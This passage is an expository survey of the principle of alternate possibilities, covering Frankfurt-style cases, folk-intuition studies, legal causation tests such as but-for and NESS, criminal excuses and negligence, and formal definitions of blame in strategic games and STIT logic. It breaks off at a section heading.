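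*Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (Mele and Robb, 1998) describes a case in which Black doesn't need a prior sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that runs alongside Jones's own thinking without affecting it. At a set moment, this process will cause Jones to decide to vote for the Republican unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. Jones's own thinking is undetermined in whatever way libertarians require. When the moment comes, he decides on his own to vote for the Republican, and the other process has no effect.

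In David Hunt's even simpler version, Jones's thinking is undetermined, but something has blocked every path in his brain that could have led to a decision to vote for the Democrat. His thoughts never reach a block, so the blocks play no part in what he decides.

Critics of these blockage cases doubt that closing every path except one differs much from determining which path Jones will take. Hunt's defenders can reply that locking the side doors of a corridor differs from pushing someone along it. But once only one decision is possible, it is hard to say what a libertarian should still regard as open. The same worry applies to Mele and Robb's case, because the process that Black starts must also prevent any other decision. The dilemma does not seem to me to defeat Frankfurt's argument, but nobody has produced a counterexample that libertarians must accept.

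### Ordinary circumstances and idle devices

Some philosophers concede Frankfurt's cases but restrict PAP to ordinary circumstances, in which no computer is set up to take over. Eleonore Stump compared the principle to Newton's physics, which is false but good enough for most purposes.

Not every Frankfurt case is strange. In an example from Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Sally, a student driver in a car with dual controls, steers right. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and steered right. A defender of the restricted principle can call this situation unusual too. The more serious problem is that a principle true only in ordinary circumstances may reflect only a correlation. Most people who deserve blame have alternatives, but that does not make alternatives the reason they deserve it.

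Neil Levy questioned Frankfurt's assumption that an idle device makes no difference to responsibility. Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* describes Levy's example. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water, which is stronger than she realises and would have stopped her if she had tried a rescue. She does not try. She may be to blame for that, but not for the child's death, which she could not have prevented. In a second version, a kindly surgeon has secretly given her an implant that would calm her if she tried. She could then have saved the child, and she *is* responsible for the death, although the implant never does anything. If an idle device can make someone responsible, perhaps one can also remove responsibility.

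Cova answers that Jillian's case involves an omission. What a person has failed to do depends on what they could have done, so the implant changes what Jillian omits, whereas Black's presence doesn't change what Jones does. Cova adds that Frankfurt's supporters don't need to compare the two situations. They can present the case with Black in it and rely on people's immediate judgement that Jones is responsible. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people do judge this way.

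### What non-philosophers think

Miller and Feltz (2011), in *Frankfurt and the folk*, found in two studies that people blamed agents who had no alternatives. Cova quotes one of their stories, which follows Mele and Robb's pattern. A security guard called Jones has a device in his brain that will make him decide, at exactly midnight, to steal a car. At midnight he decides on his own to steal it, so the device has no effect.

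Cova gave this story to 200 people. Of the 179 who agreed that Jones could not have avoided the theft, 163 (91%) held him morally responsible. Most explained their answer by saying that he had made a choice or had acted on his own, and hardly anyone mentioned that he would have done the same without the device. This fits Frankfurt's account of how we judge Jones, although the result comes from only one story.

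A much larger survey supports the result. For *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) recruited 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Of these, 2,887 read about a man who decides to kill a friend while scientists stand ready to change his mind if he decides against it. The other 2,381 read about a man who murders his family in a universe where earlier events cause everything that happens. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story they read, 2,525 and 1,645 remained. Both groups tended to hold the killer responsible. American, European and Middle Eastern participants blamed a killer more if he was the ultimate source of his act, but this mattered little to Asian participants.

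The comprehension check for Martin's story was weaker than Cova's. The researchers asked only whether the scientists had to interfere, so some participants may have believed that Martin could have resisted them. The scientists' method encourages that belief, because they would have strengthened Martin's desire and reasons to kill rather than moving his arm.

Another worry is that anger at a crime in a story may lead people to blame someone whom their own principles would excuse. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, found signs of this among students at the University of Utah. They described a deterministic universe, with no intervener like Black, and asked some students whether anyone there could be fully responsible for their actions. To this abstract question, 86% said no. Other students read that a man called Bill burns his family to death in that universe,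 and 72% of them held him fully responsible. With a shorter story in which Bill stabs his family, the figure was 50%. In a further experiment, most students thought that a rapist in the deterministic universe could be fully responsible but a tax cheat could not. The groups were small (one comparison involved 41 students), but the pattern gives some reason to distrust a high rate of blame in a story about murder, and less reason to distrust one in a story about a stolen car.

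People's answers also depend on whether the compulsion operates. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which kidnappers give a man a drug that makes disobedience impossible and order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, but their ratings were low even then. In the Frankfurt stories, where the device is never activated, people commonly blame the agent.

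Together these results count against the old claim that PAP is self-evident, but they cannot settle whether it is true. The stories stipulate that Jones has no alternative, and the dilemma is about whether that stipulation is consistent with his being responsible. *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions* (2015) adds a reason for caution about such stories in general. In its first experiment, with 106 participants, people's beliefs about free will in the real world hardly predicted their judgements about an imaginary person whose action was determined (the correlation was 0.13). *Frankfurt-Style Cases and Moral Responsibility* argues that the intuitive judgement about Jones, however widespread, is evidence that further considerations can easily defeat.

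The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reported little consensus, and that remains true. In 2026 philosophers were proposing new dilemmas meant to cover every standard Frankfurt case, including those without an early sign.

### What would replace the principle

If PAP is false, something else must explain why "I had no choice" is so often a good excuse. Frankfurt's answer is that we take the speaker to be explaining why he acted, which is more than the words literally mean. A thief who knew he had stolen for fun would mislead us by saying "I had no choice", even if the words were true.

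Frankfurt considered the principle that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *because* he could not have done otherwise. He rejected this, since someone might act partly for that reason and partly because he wanted to. He instead proposed that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, the panicked Jones is not responsible, but the level-headed one is. So is a willing addict, whose craving is irresistible but who would not want to be without it. The low ratings for the willing man on the kidnappers' drug suggest that many people would be more lenient.

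Young (2016), in *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities as Sufficient but not Necessary*, proposes a different test, under which an agent is responsible for an act if he would do the same thing in a twin world where he has alternatives. This gives the expected verdict on Jones and Black, but it seems to go wrong with the panicked Jones. He had already decided on the act and would have carried it out without the threat, so he passes the test, although fear alone made him act. What someone would have done with more options therefore does not always show why they acted.

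Fischer and Ravizza offer the most developed replacement. They distinguish *regulative control*, the power to do one thing or another, from *guidance control*. Sally lacks regulative control over the car's direction, but she has guidance control because she steers the car to the right herself. They hold that responsibility requires only guidance control, and that an agent has it if the process that actually produced the act responds to reasons.

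*Reasons-responsiveness* is the disposition of a decision process to produce a different choice if there were sufficient reason for one. To test Jones for it, we identify the process that led to his vote, which is his own ordinary deliberation. We leave out the device, because it did nothing. Then we change the reasons, for example by supposing that Jones had learned that the Republican candidate takes bribes, and ask whether the same process would have led him to vote for the Democrat. If so, it responds to reasons. Leaving determinism aside, the two accounts compare as follows:

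| Situation | Could Jones have voted for the Democrat? | Did the process behind his vote respond to reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| no device | yes | yes |
| idle device | no | yes |
| device causes the vote | no | no |

Under PAP, the device excuses Jones whether it intervenes or stays idle, but an idle device does not change how responsible he is under Fischer and Ravizza's account.

The new test is still a counterfactual, but it is about Jones's decision process rather than the options open to him. With Black's device in place, Jones could never have voted for the Democrat, whether or not anyone bribed him, but the test depends on what his deliberation would have produced if left alone. It is therefore still difficult to decide which facts to hold fixed, because we have to say what counts as the same process and how many reasons it must respond to. A kleptomaniac who would stop only if a policeman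 were standing beside her responds to one reason, and few people would call that control.

Reasons-responsiveness looks compatible with determinism, so a compatibilist who adopts it can hold Kurt responsible for taking the lunch without claiming that he could have left it. Incompatibilists reply that Black does not actually intervene, whereas if determinism is true, prior causes determine everything Jones does. *Source incompatibilists* therefore argue that determinism would excuse people because it puts the ultimate source of their acts in the distant past, not because it removes their alternatives. Pereboom, who devised the tax case against PAP, is a source incompatibilist.

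### Omissions and consequences

Even a successful Frankfurt case would show only that PAP is false of *actions*. The version for omissions looks harder to refute. If the sea is too rough for any rescue, Luke is not responsible for failing to save the swimmer, even if he stayed ashore out of indifference. A Frankfurt case for omissions has to place the obstacle in the agent's mind. Suppose instead that the sea is calm and Luke does nothing out of laziness, but a dormant fear would have paralysed him if he had even considered a rescue. He does seem responsible for failing to try, although he could not have tried.

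When several people contribute to an outcome, the relevant version of the principle is the one about consequences. The Republican's extra vote, like Sean's ruined tea, would have come about anyway. Van Inwagen concluded that the principle about consequences can be true even if PAP for actions is false. William Rowe disagreed. In his example, you are on a train heading for a safe stopping place, and you throw a switch that sends it down a track where somebody has tied a dog. Peter would have thrown the switch if you had not, so you could not have prevented the dog's death. Rowe holds that you caused the death and are responsible for it. If he is right, definitions that limit responsibility to outcomes you could have prevented, such as the usual one in game models, are too narrow.

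## How the law asks whether harm could have been avoided

Courts also face cases like Rowe's, in which the harm would have happened anyway. They ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is a question of causation, and separately whether the defendant could have acted lawfully, which is a question of culpability, or fault.

Causation and fault can occur separately. If a running child knocks a guest into a Ming vase, the guest causes the harm but is not at fault. If a man gives his rival a slow poison and the rival dies of an unrelated stroke within the hour, the man did not cause the death. He is still guilty of attempted murder, and he could have chosen not to give the poison.

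### The but-for test

Under the *but-for test*, conduct is a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In a negligence case, according to Robertson (2009), the court imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

When deciding whether wrongful conduct caused a harm, the law holds everything fixed except the wrongful part of the conduct. Suppose a hotel negligently keeps no lifebuoy by its pool, and a guest drowns. The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the pool had a lifebuoy, not if the hotel had no pool. If the guest was swimming alone at night, nobody would have thrown the lifebuoy, so its absence did not cause the death. Philosophers disagree about which facts to hold fixed when asking what someone could have done.

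But the test counts too many things as causes. The guest would also be alive if the architect had never designed the pool. Courts therefore add a second requirement, traditionally called *legal* or *proximate* cause, which limits how far responsibility extends. Suppose a rotten tree falls on a speeding tram. At a lawful speed the tram would have been somewhere else, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But speeding is negligent because it makes collisions more likely, and a falling tree is not that kind of risk, so the speeding does not meet the second requirement.

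In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) blame much confusion on lawyers who use the word "cause" for both requirements. They argue that the first is a factual question and the second is a moral and legal question about who should be held responsible for the result.

### When two fires each suffice

Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would still have burned without it. Under that test, each person escapes liability because the other was careless too. Lawyers and philosophers call such cases *overdetermined*. Wright and Puppe reject the common assumption that they are rare, and criticise several attempts to rescue the but-for test.

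One attempt describes the harm in more detail. If the harm is "destruction by two fires", each fire was necessary for it. But this method could make anything a cause. If we describe a death as "the death of a man wearing a hat", the hat becomes necessary for it and so counts as a cause.

Another attempt, which German lawyers call the formula of alternatives, considers the possible causes together. It counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm but removing all of them would have. This works for the fires. But suppose someone drinks a lethal dose of slow poison and an attacker beheads her before it takes effect. She would have survived only if neither the poisoning nor the beheading had happened, so the formula wrongly counts the poison as a cause of her death by beheading.

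Many American courts instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Wright and Puppe object that "factor" merely restates the question, while "substantial" adds a judgement about importance that belongs to legal responsibility. Weigand (2019) quotes the torts scholar Dan Dobbs's remark that the phrase is "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand agrees with Wright and Puppe about the phrase, though he defends the but-for test in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*.

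### The NESS test

Richard Wright's own solution dates from 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, he built on work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. He defined a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. More exactly, a condition *c* is a cause of a harm if there is a set *S* of conditions such that

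- every condition in *S* was actually present, and *c* is one of them;
- *S* was sufficient for the harm; and
- *S* without *c* would not have been sufficient.

For the first fire, *S* consists of that fire, the dry timber and the air, but not the second fire. This set was enough to burn down the house, but the timber and air alone would not have been. So the first fire is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

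The poison is different because death by poisoning takes time. A sufficient set would have to include the victim's staying alive until the poison killed her, and she died before then. So only the axe blow is a cause. A critic can fairly object that we need to know how she died before we can tell which set was complete. But the but-for test also requires knowledge of how things work, because we need it to say what would have happened without the defendant.

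The NESS test also covers cases in which nobody's conduct alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose three factories, A, B and C, pollute a river, and pollution from any two is enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had not polluted, the other two would still have killed the fish, and no factory could have killed them alone. But A and B form a sufficient set in which each is necessary. The same is true of B and C and of A and C, so all three are causes.

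| Conduct | Harm would not have happened without it | Enough without the other conduct | Cause under NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of two polluters, both needed | yes | no | yes |
| one of two fires, each enough | no | yes | yes |
| one of three polluters, any two enough | no | no | yes |
| slow poison before the beheading | no | yes | no |

The third row is the controversial one. Weigand warns that courts may find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. He takes this as a reason to keep the but-for test, while a supporter of NESS would answer that otherwise nobody killed the fish. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept his analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it. (Researchers in artificial intelligence have since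 built formal causal models for similar puzzles.)

The NESS test also supports Rowe's verdict on the runaway train. You threw the switch and Peter did not, so your act, not his, is part of the set of conditions that caused the dog's death. But you may not owe the full price of the dog. Wright and Puppe describe a separate "no worse off" limit, which can reduce or remove liability when something for which nobody is responsible would almost certainly have caused the same injury. The law can therefore treat someone as a cause of a harm they could not have prevented, and still consider that the harm was inevitable when deciding liability.

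### Burrage v. United States

The choice of test can determine how long someone spends in prison, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge in which he smoked marijuana, injected stolen oxycodone, and then injected heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. His blood also contained other drugs. Under federal law, a dealer faces at least twenty years in prison if death "results from" the use of a drug he supplied.

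Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The jury convicted Burrage, and he received twenty years.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. A baseball team's 1–0 victory results from its only home run, but nobody would say a 5–2 victory resulted from an early home run that the team didn't need. Under the same test, a court can still convict someone who poisons a man already weakened by disease, if the man would have lived without the poison.

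The government pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug, and it wanted a test that would cover them. Scalia replied that nobody could say how large a drug's contribution had to be, or whether making death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely would be enough. He added that Burrage could still get a substantial sentence for selling heroin.

The court did not decide what should happen when each of two causes would have been enough alone, such as a stabbing and a shooting that are both fatal, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Wright and Puppe list *Burrage* among the rulings that, in their view, wrongly deny causation by insisting on the but-for test. If any two of Banka's drugs would have stopped his breathing, the heroin was like one of the three factories. But the prosecution would have had to prove this about the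 drugs beyond reasonable doubt, and the court was interpreting one phrase in a criminal statute, not giving a general theory of causation.

### Guilt as a wrong decision

Causation alone does not justify punishment, and in 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice stated unusually plainly what else is required (BGHSt 2, 194, at 200). A lawyer had extracted fees from a client by threatening to abandon her defence, and said he had believed he was entitled to do so. The court held that a mistake about the law excuses a person only if they could not have avoided it.

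The court wrote that a judgment of guilt blames the offender for deciding in favour of wrongdoing "although he could have acted in a legally required way" (translated by Hörnle, 2016, in *Guilt and Choice in Criminal Law Theory*). Hörnle, a German professor of criminal law, notes that this is close to PAP but narrower, because it emphasises whether the offender could have *decided* otherwise. The court gave no argument for this view. Some scholars read the passage as a rejection of Nazi contempt for human beings. Hörnle suggests in *Kriminalstrafe ohne Schuldvorwurf* (2013) that after years of chaos it may also have been comforting to think that people at least controlled their own decisions.

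Hörnle thinks the doctrine is mistaken. In her example, Mrs Miller stabs her husband at 10.05 pm during an argument. A court that blames her for not deciding otherwise is claiming that she could have done so at 10.05 pm, and that factual claim has to be true. Hörnle argues that Mrs Miller's decision depended on the state of her brain at that moment, which her whole life had shaped, and that any randomness in her nerve cells would make it even less fair to blame her. She concludes that courts should blame Mrs Miller for violating her husband's rights, without considering whether she could have decided otherwise.

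This argument holds the entire state of the brain fixed, which compatibilists reject. Hörnle answers that counterfactuals are of little use to judges, who must describe events as they were, but judges rely on counterfactuals whenever they apply the but-for test. Her better point is that defendants deserve a convincing explanation of why they are to blame, and "you would have acted differently if you had decided to" is not one.

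### Involuntary acts, threats and impulses

Criminal courts rarely investigate whether a particular defendant could have decided otherwise. They assume that an ordinary adult could, and consider specific reasons for an exception.

The most basic exception is for movements that are not voluntary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mark, who breaks into Ken's house while sleepwalking or under hypnosis. A driver who loses consciousness in an epileptic seizure does not act voluntarily at that moment either, but through tracing, a court can convict him for choosing to drive when he knew he was prone to seizures.

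However, a voluntary act need not be avoidable. If Frankfurt's Jones had decided on his own to shoot somebody, he would have moved his finger voluntarily, even though Black's device ruled out any other decision. A court would have little reason to acquit him, since the device played no part in what he did.

Someone who acts under duress does have an alternative. Keyne could have refused the mugger and risked being shot. Courts commonly ask whether the threat was serious enough that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in, and English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. Because an alternative existed, Hörnle explains the excuse by arguing that much of the wrong belongs to whoever made the threat and that the state must not demand that citizens sacrifice their lives, rather than by a lack of choice.

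The hardest cases involve people who know an act is wrong but say they could not stop themselves. Under England's M'Naghten rules of 1843, a defendant is insane only if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Some American courts added an *irresistible impulse* test, which excuses a defendant whose mental illness took away his power to resist. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of 1962, uses a broader version. It excuses people who lack "substantial capacity" to conform their conduct to the law.

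Critics of the control test object that nobody can reliably tell an impulse a person could not resist from one he did not resist. Congress removed the test from federal law in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Reagan. German law still excuses people who cannot act on their understanding of right and wrong. Hörnle thinks nothing is lost under narrower rules, such as Norway's.

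Some courts have asked whether the defendant would have done the same thing with a policeman at his elbow. This test is probably too strict, since courts applying it would convict even a kleptomaniac who could be stopped only by a policeman's presence.

### Fair opportunity

Hart explained most of these excuses with one principle, that it is fair to punish people only if, when they acted, they had the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them.

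The American philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin developed this into a general account of responsibility in 2013. In their view, a person has a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing only if she has both *normative competence* and *situational control*. Normative competence has a cognitive part, the ability to recognise what is right and wrong, and a volitional part, the ability to act accordingly. Severe delusions may take away the first ability, and a severe compulsion may take away the second. Situational control means that her circumstances do not unfairly interfere. Keyne is fully competent but lacks situational control because of the mugger.

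Under PAP, it is hard to explain why duress excuses Keyne, since he had an alternative. The fair opportunity account can excuse him because he could not fairly be expected to take that alternative. Fair opportunity also comes in degrees, so it can support a reduced sentence as well as an acquittal.

But like the simplest argument for PAP, the account relies on a notion of fairness that people who disagree about blame may not share. An incompatibilist can say that nobody has a fair opportunity to do what the past and the laws of nature rule out. Hart's reference to *normal* capacities suggests the reply that a healthy adult has them whether or not determinism is true.

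### The reasonable person

In negligence cases, courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a *reasonable person*, an imagined person of ordinary prudence and skill, and mostly ignore whether the defendant personally could have met that standard.

In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, and it caught fire after people had warned him that it might. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking "the highest order of intelligence", but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal ruled on a learner driver who had hit a lamp post and broken her instructor's kneecap. She had probably done the best she could, but the court held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver.

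Civil courts have good reasons to hold people to a common standard of care, whatever their individual abilities. A broken kneecap does the victim the same harm whoever broke it, other road users cannot know how skilled each driver is, and a court cannot easily measure how much care a person was capable of. An order to pay compensation also need not imply moral blame. The law does make some allowances. For example, it compares a child with other children of the same age and does not expect a blind person to see.

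These reasons are much weaker in criminal law. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a fourteen-year-old girl with learning difficulties, who had been out all night, poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it. The magistrates found that she would not have recognised the danger even if she had thought about it. An English appeal court nevertheless ruled that she was guilty of criminal damage, because the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The House of Lords abandoned that test in 2003.

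The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on PAP gives a similar example, in which a mild provocation compels an emotionally disturbed man to kill. Because a reasonable person would have ignored the provocation, the law convicts him of murder rather than the lesser crime of manslaughter.

If such a conviction expresses moral blame, it conflicts with PAP. Tracing can resolve the conflict for the learner, who chose to drive, but not for the girl. Hart proposed asking two questions in criminal cases: whether the defendant failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, and whether this defendant, with her actual capacities, could have taken them. The girl in the shed would have been acquitted on the second question.

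### Omissions and duties

Both of the law's counterfactual questions lead to too many culprits when applied to omissions. Suppose Luke the lifeguard watches a swimmer drown in a calm sea while ten strong swimmers sunbathe nearby. Each of the eleven could have gone in, and the swimmer would have lived if any of them had, so each passes the but-for test and satisfies the version of PAP for omissions.

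Wright argues in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a result by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. A rescue fails to happen because nobody starts it, which is as true of the sunbathers as of Luke. Wright therefore does not exclude the sunbathers by denying that omissions can be causes.

The law distinguishes Luke from a sunbather by duty. Luke had a duty to rescue swimmers because he had taken the job. Parents have duties to their children, and people who create a danger often have a duty to deal with it. English law generally places no such duty on strangers. German law requires everyone to give reasonable help in an accident, but the penalty for failing to do so is far lower than for homicide. In either system, showing that a sunbather could have saved the swimmer does not establish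 that she had the same duty as Luke.

### Whether the law cares about determinism

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse argues that determinism plays no part in criminal law. No crime or defence includes it as an element, and a defendant cannot win an acquittal by proving that earlier events caused his act. Morse holds that the law excuses a person with severe delusions because he could not reason properly, not because his act had causes, since every act has causes.

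This accurately describes what happens at trial, but some judges have linked the foundations of criminal law to free will. In its 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that criminal law presupposes people who can decide between right and wrong "by virtue of their freedom of will". In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court tied the requirement of a guilty mind to a "belief in freedom of the human will". Hörnle distinguishes between using free will to justify punishment as an institution and using it to blame a particular offender. The 2009 ruling does the former, so it is compatible with Morse's claim about trials, but not with the claim that the law has no interest in free will.

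The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if the law ignores determinism because alternatives matter little in law, this could be part of a case against PAP in morality too. But the excuses suggest that alternatives do matter in law. The law would not punish Luke for failing to rescue anyone while he was locked in his hut, and it does not punish Mark for walking in his sleep. A compatibilist can explain why the law accepts these excuses but ignores determinism. Courts ask whether a person had the usual capacities and a reasonable chance to use them, and in that sense of "could", people can do otherwise even if determinism is true.

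## The test in one-shot games

Courts can rely on common sense about what people are able to do, but logicians who want to define "could have prevented it" exactly must first list everyone's possible actions and the result of each combination. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives such a definition for *one-shot games*, in which all agents act once, at the same time.

Naumov and Tao begin with a shooting in Southern California in July 2018, when a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather on two charges. As a convicted felon, he broke California law simply by having a gun. The second charge, child endangerment, is different because nothing he did made the death certain. Naumov and Tao's definition covers this second kind of responsibility, for failing to prevent a result.

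### The definition

A *play* is one complete way a game can go. It consists of an action profile and an outcome, and the same profile may lead to more than one outcome. The model of the shooting has three plays: the grandfather hides the gun and the girl lives, he leaves it exposed and she lives, or he leaves it exposed and she dies.

Let *C* be a coalition and *p* a statement about a play, such as "the girl dies". *C* is *blamable* for *p* in a play if *p* is true in that play and *C* had a joint action such that *p* is false in every play where *C* takes it. In the notation below, B(*C*, *p*) means that *C* is blamable for *p*, and (δ, ω) ⊩ *p* means that *p* is true in the play with action profile δ and outcome ω.

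```
(δ, ω) ⊩ B(C, p)   if and only if

  1.  (δ, ω) ⊩ p, and
  2.  C has a joint action s such that p is false
      in every play (δ', ω') in which C does s
```

The joint action *s* must prevent the outcome whatever everybody else does and whatever happens by chance. In the third play, the grandfather is blamable for the girl's death because she lives in every play in which he hides the gun. Later papers, such as Naumov and Tao's *Counterfactual and seeing-to-it responsibilities in strategic games*, call the same idea *counterfactual responsibility*.

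Now suppose both factories on the river pollute it and the fish die. If factory A had kept its waste out of the water, the fish would have lived whether or not B polluted. So A is blamable for their death, and by the same reasoning so is B.

Jiang and Naumov apply the definition to an accident that happened to Naumov's uncle soon after he bought his first car. As he approached a junction, the light turned yellow and he braked, as the law required. A lorry behind him smashed into the car, broke his neck and pushed the car through the junction. (He recovered.) The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, which gives this table:

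| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncle brakes** | collision | collision |
| **Uncle continues** | no collision | no collision |

The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, so he is counterfactually responsible for it. The lorry driver is not, because neither of his actions rules it out. The table starts when the light changes, so it doesn't show why the lorry was so close behind, which most people would want to know. If it also included the driver's earlier choice of how much distance to keep, and a larger gap would have prevented the collision, he would be responsible too. Tracing therefore has a simple counterpart in games, provided the modeller includes the earlier choice in the table.

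### What follows from the definition

Naumov and Tao list eight axioms for reasoning about blame. Three are routine. One of these, for example, implies that nobody is blamable for something that did not happen. The other five show more about the definition. In the table, □*p* means that *p* is true in every play of the game and ◇*p* that it is true in at least one. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∅ is the coalition with no members. (Naumov and Tao write N for □.)

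| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| None to Blame | ¬B(∅, *p*) |
| Monotonicity | B(*C*, *p*) → B(*D*, *p*), if *D* contains every member of *C* |
| Fairness | B(*C*, *p*) → □(*p* → B(*C*, *p*)) |
| Joint Responsibility | (◇B(*C*, *p*) ∧ ◇B(*D*, *q*)) → ((*p* ∨ *q*) → B(*C* ∪ *D*, *p* ∨ *q*)), if *C* and *D* have no member in common |
| Blame for Cause | □(*p* → *q*) → (B(*C*, *q*) → (*p* → B(*C*, *p*))) |

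None to Blame holds because a coalition without members cannot prevent anything. It does not imply that somebody is always to blame, because if an outcome occurs in every play, even the coalition of all agents could not have prevented it.

Under Monotonicity, a blamable coalition stays blamable when bystanders join it. If factory A is blamable for the dead fish, so is the coalition of factory A and a man who was fishing there, because A's clean action works whatever the man does. Calling a coalition blamable therefore means only that it contained enough power to prevent the outcome, and it would be a mistake to spread the blame over its members. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance note in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that a related definition of theirs has the same property, and they recommend looking at the smallest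 coalitions that qualify.

Fairness means that if a coalition is blamable for an event in one play, it is blamable for that event in every play where it happens, whatever the coalition did in that play. Suppose the grandfather had a third option, to put the gun on a high shelf that the boy might or might not reach. If he does this and the boy gets the gun down and shoots his cousin, the grandfather is exactly as blamable as if he had left it on the kitchen table, because in both cases he could have locked it away.

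Joint Responsibility combines the powers of two separate coalitions. Suppose a girl's grandfather can lock up a gun and her mother can lock up some poisonous medicine. The mother locks up the medicine, the grandfather leaves the gun out, and the girl gets shot. The grandfather is blamable for the shooting. Neither adult alone is blamable for the statement "the girl was shot or poisoned", because the grandfather could not have ruled out poisoning by locking up the gun, and the mother could not have ruled out a shooting. Together they could have ruled out both, so the coalition of the two is blamable for the statement, although the mother did everything she could.

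The last axiom, Blame for Cause, extends blame from general statements to more specific ones. If *p* cannot be true without *q*, then anyone blamable for *q* is also blamable for *p* when *p* is true. A factory that is blamable for the death of the fish is also blamable for "the fish died and the water turned brown", if both happened. The reverse does not hold. In an example from *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021), an agent has two actions, one of which kills Alice and the other Bob. An agent who kills Alice is blamable for her death but not for the more general fact that Alice or Bob is dead. Under this definition, whether an agent is blamable for an event therefore depends on how the event is described.

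Naumov and Tao prove that their system is sound and complete. Soundness means that every statement that follows from the axioms is true in every play of every game. Completeness means that every statement in their language that is true in every play of every game follows from the axioms. To prove completeness, they take any statement that the axioms do not imply and construct a game in which it is false. The agents in this game act by vetoing statements, and the members of a coalition that could be blamable for a statement can make it false if they all veto it.

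So the eight axioms are enough to derive everything that follows from the definition and can be expressed in the language. One consequence is that anyone blamable for something is also blamable for being blamable, since preventing that thing would have spared them the blame. But the proof does not show that the definition matches what people mean by blame, because a poor definition can also have a sound and complete logic.

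### Seeing to it

The grandfather's first charge illustrates another form of responsibility, in which an agent's own action guarantees the result. Logicians call this *seeing to it* and study it in STIT logic (from "sees to it that"). *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who analysed "doing" around the year 1100 as making something be so or not be so. Belnap developed the modern theory with Michael Perloff in the 1980s, and others, including John Horty and Ming Xu, extended it.

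STIT logic pictures time as a tree that branches toward the future. Each complete path through the tree is a possible *history*. An agent usually cannot pick out a single history, but by acting can rule some of them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) gives two conditions for the agent to see to it that *p*:

1. *p* is true in every history that is compatible with what the agent does.
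2. *p* is false in some history that was still possible when the agent acted.

A simpler version, the *Chellas stit*, uses only the first condition, which implies that everyone always sees to it that 1 + 1 = 2. The *deliberative stit*, which Horty made prominent and which *The deliberative stit* examines in detail, adds the second condition, that *p* was not inevitable. Despite the name, this condition doesn't require planning or intention, or that the agent could have prevented *p*.

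Belnap thought his logic could help with the debate about free will. He complained that it is hard to say in ordinary language what "otherwise" means in "could have done otherwise", because "one runs out of places to put a negation". Suppose a father saw to it that his children got an education. Belnap proposed asking whether the father could have seen to it that he did *not* see to it.

In *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2021) found that one form of responsibility, being blamable for something, can be defined through the other, seeing to it. An agent is blamable for *p* exactly when *p* is true and the agent saw to it that they did not see to it that *p* was false. In other words, *p* is true, but the agent could have ruled it out by taking a different action.

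The reverse translation is impossible, as a slightly simplified version of their proof shows. Alice has three buttons. The first always turns on a lamp, and the third turns it on or leaves it off at random. The second works like the first in one game and like the third in another. Alice presses the second button and the lamp goes on. She saw to it that the lamp went on in the first game but not in the second. No statement about blame can distinguish the games, because what Alice could have prevented is the same in both.

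### The clemency board and the governor

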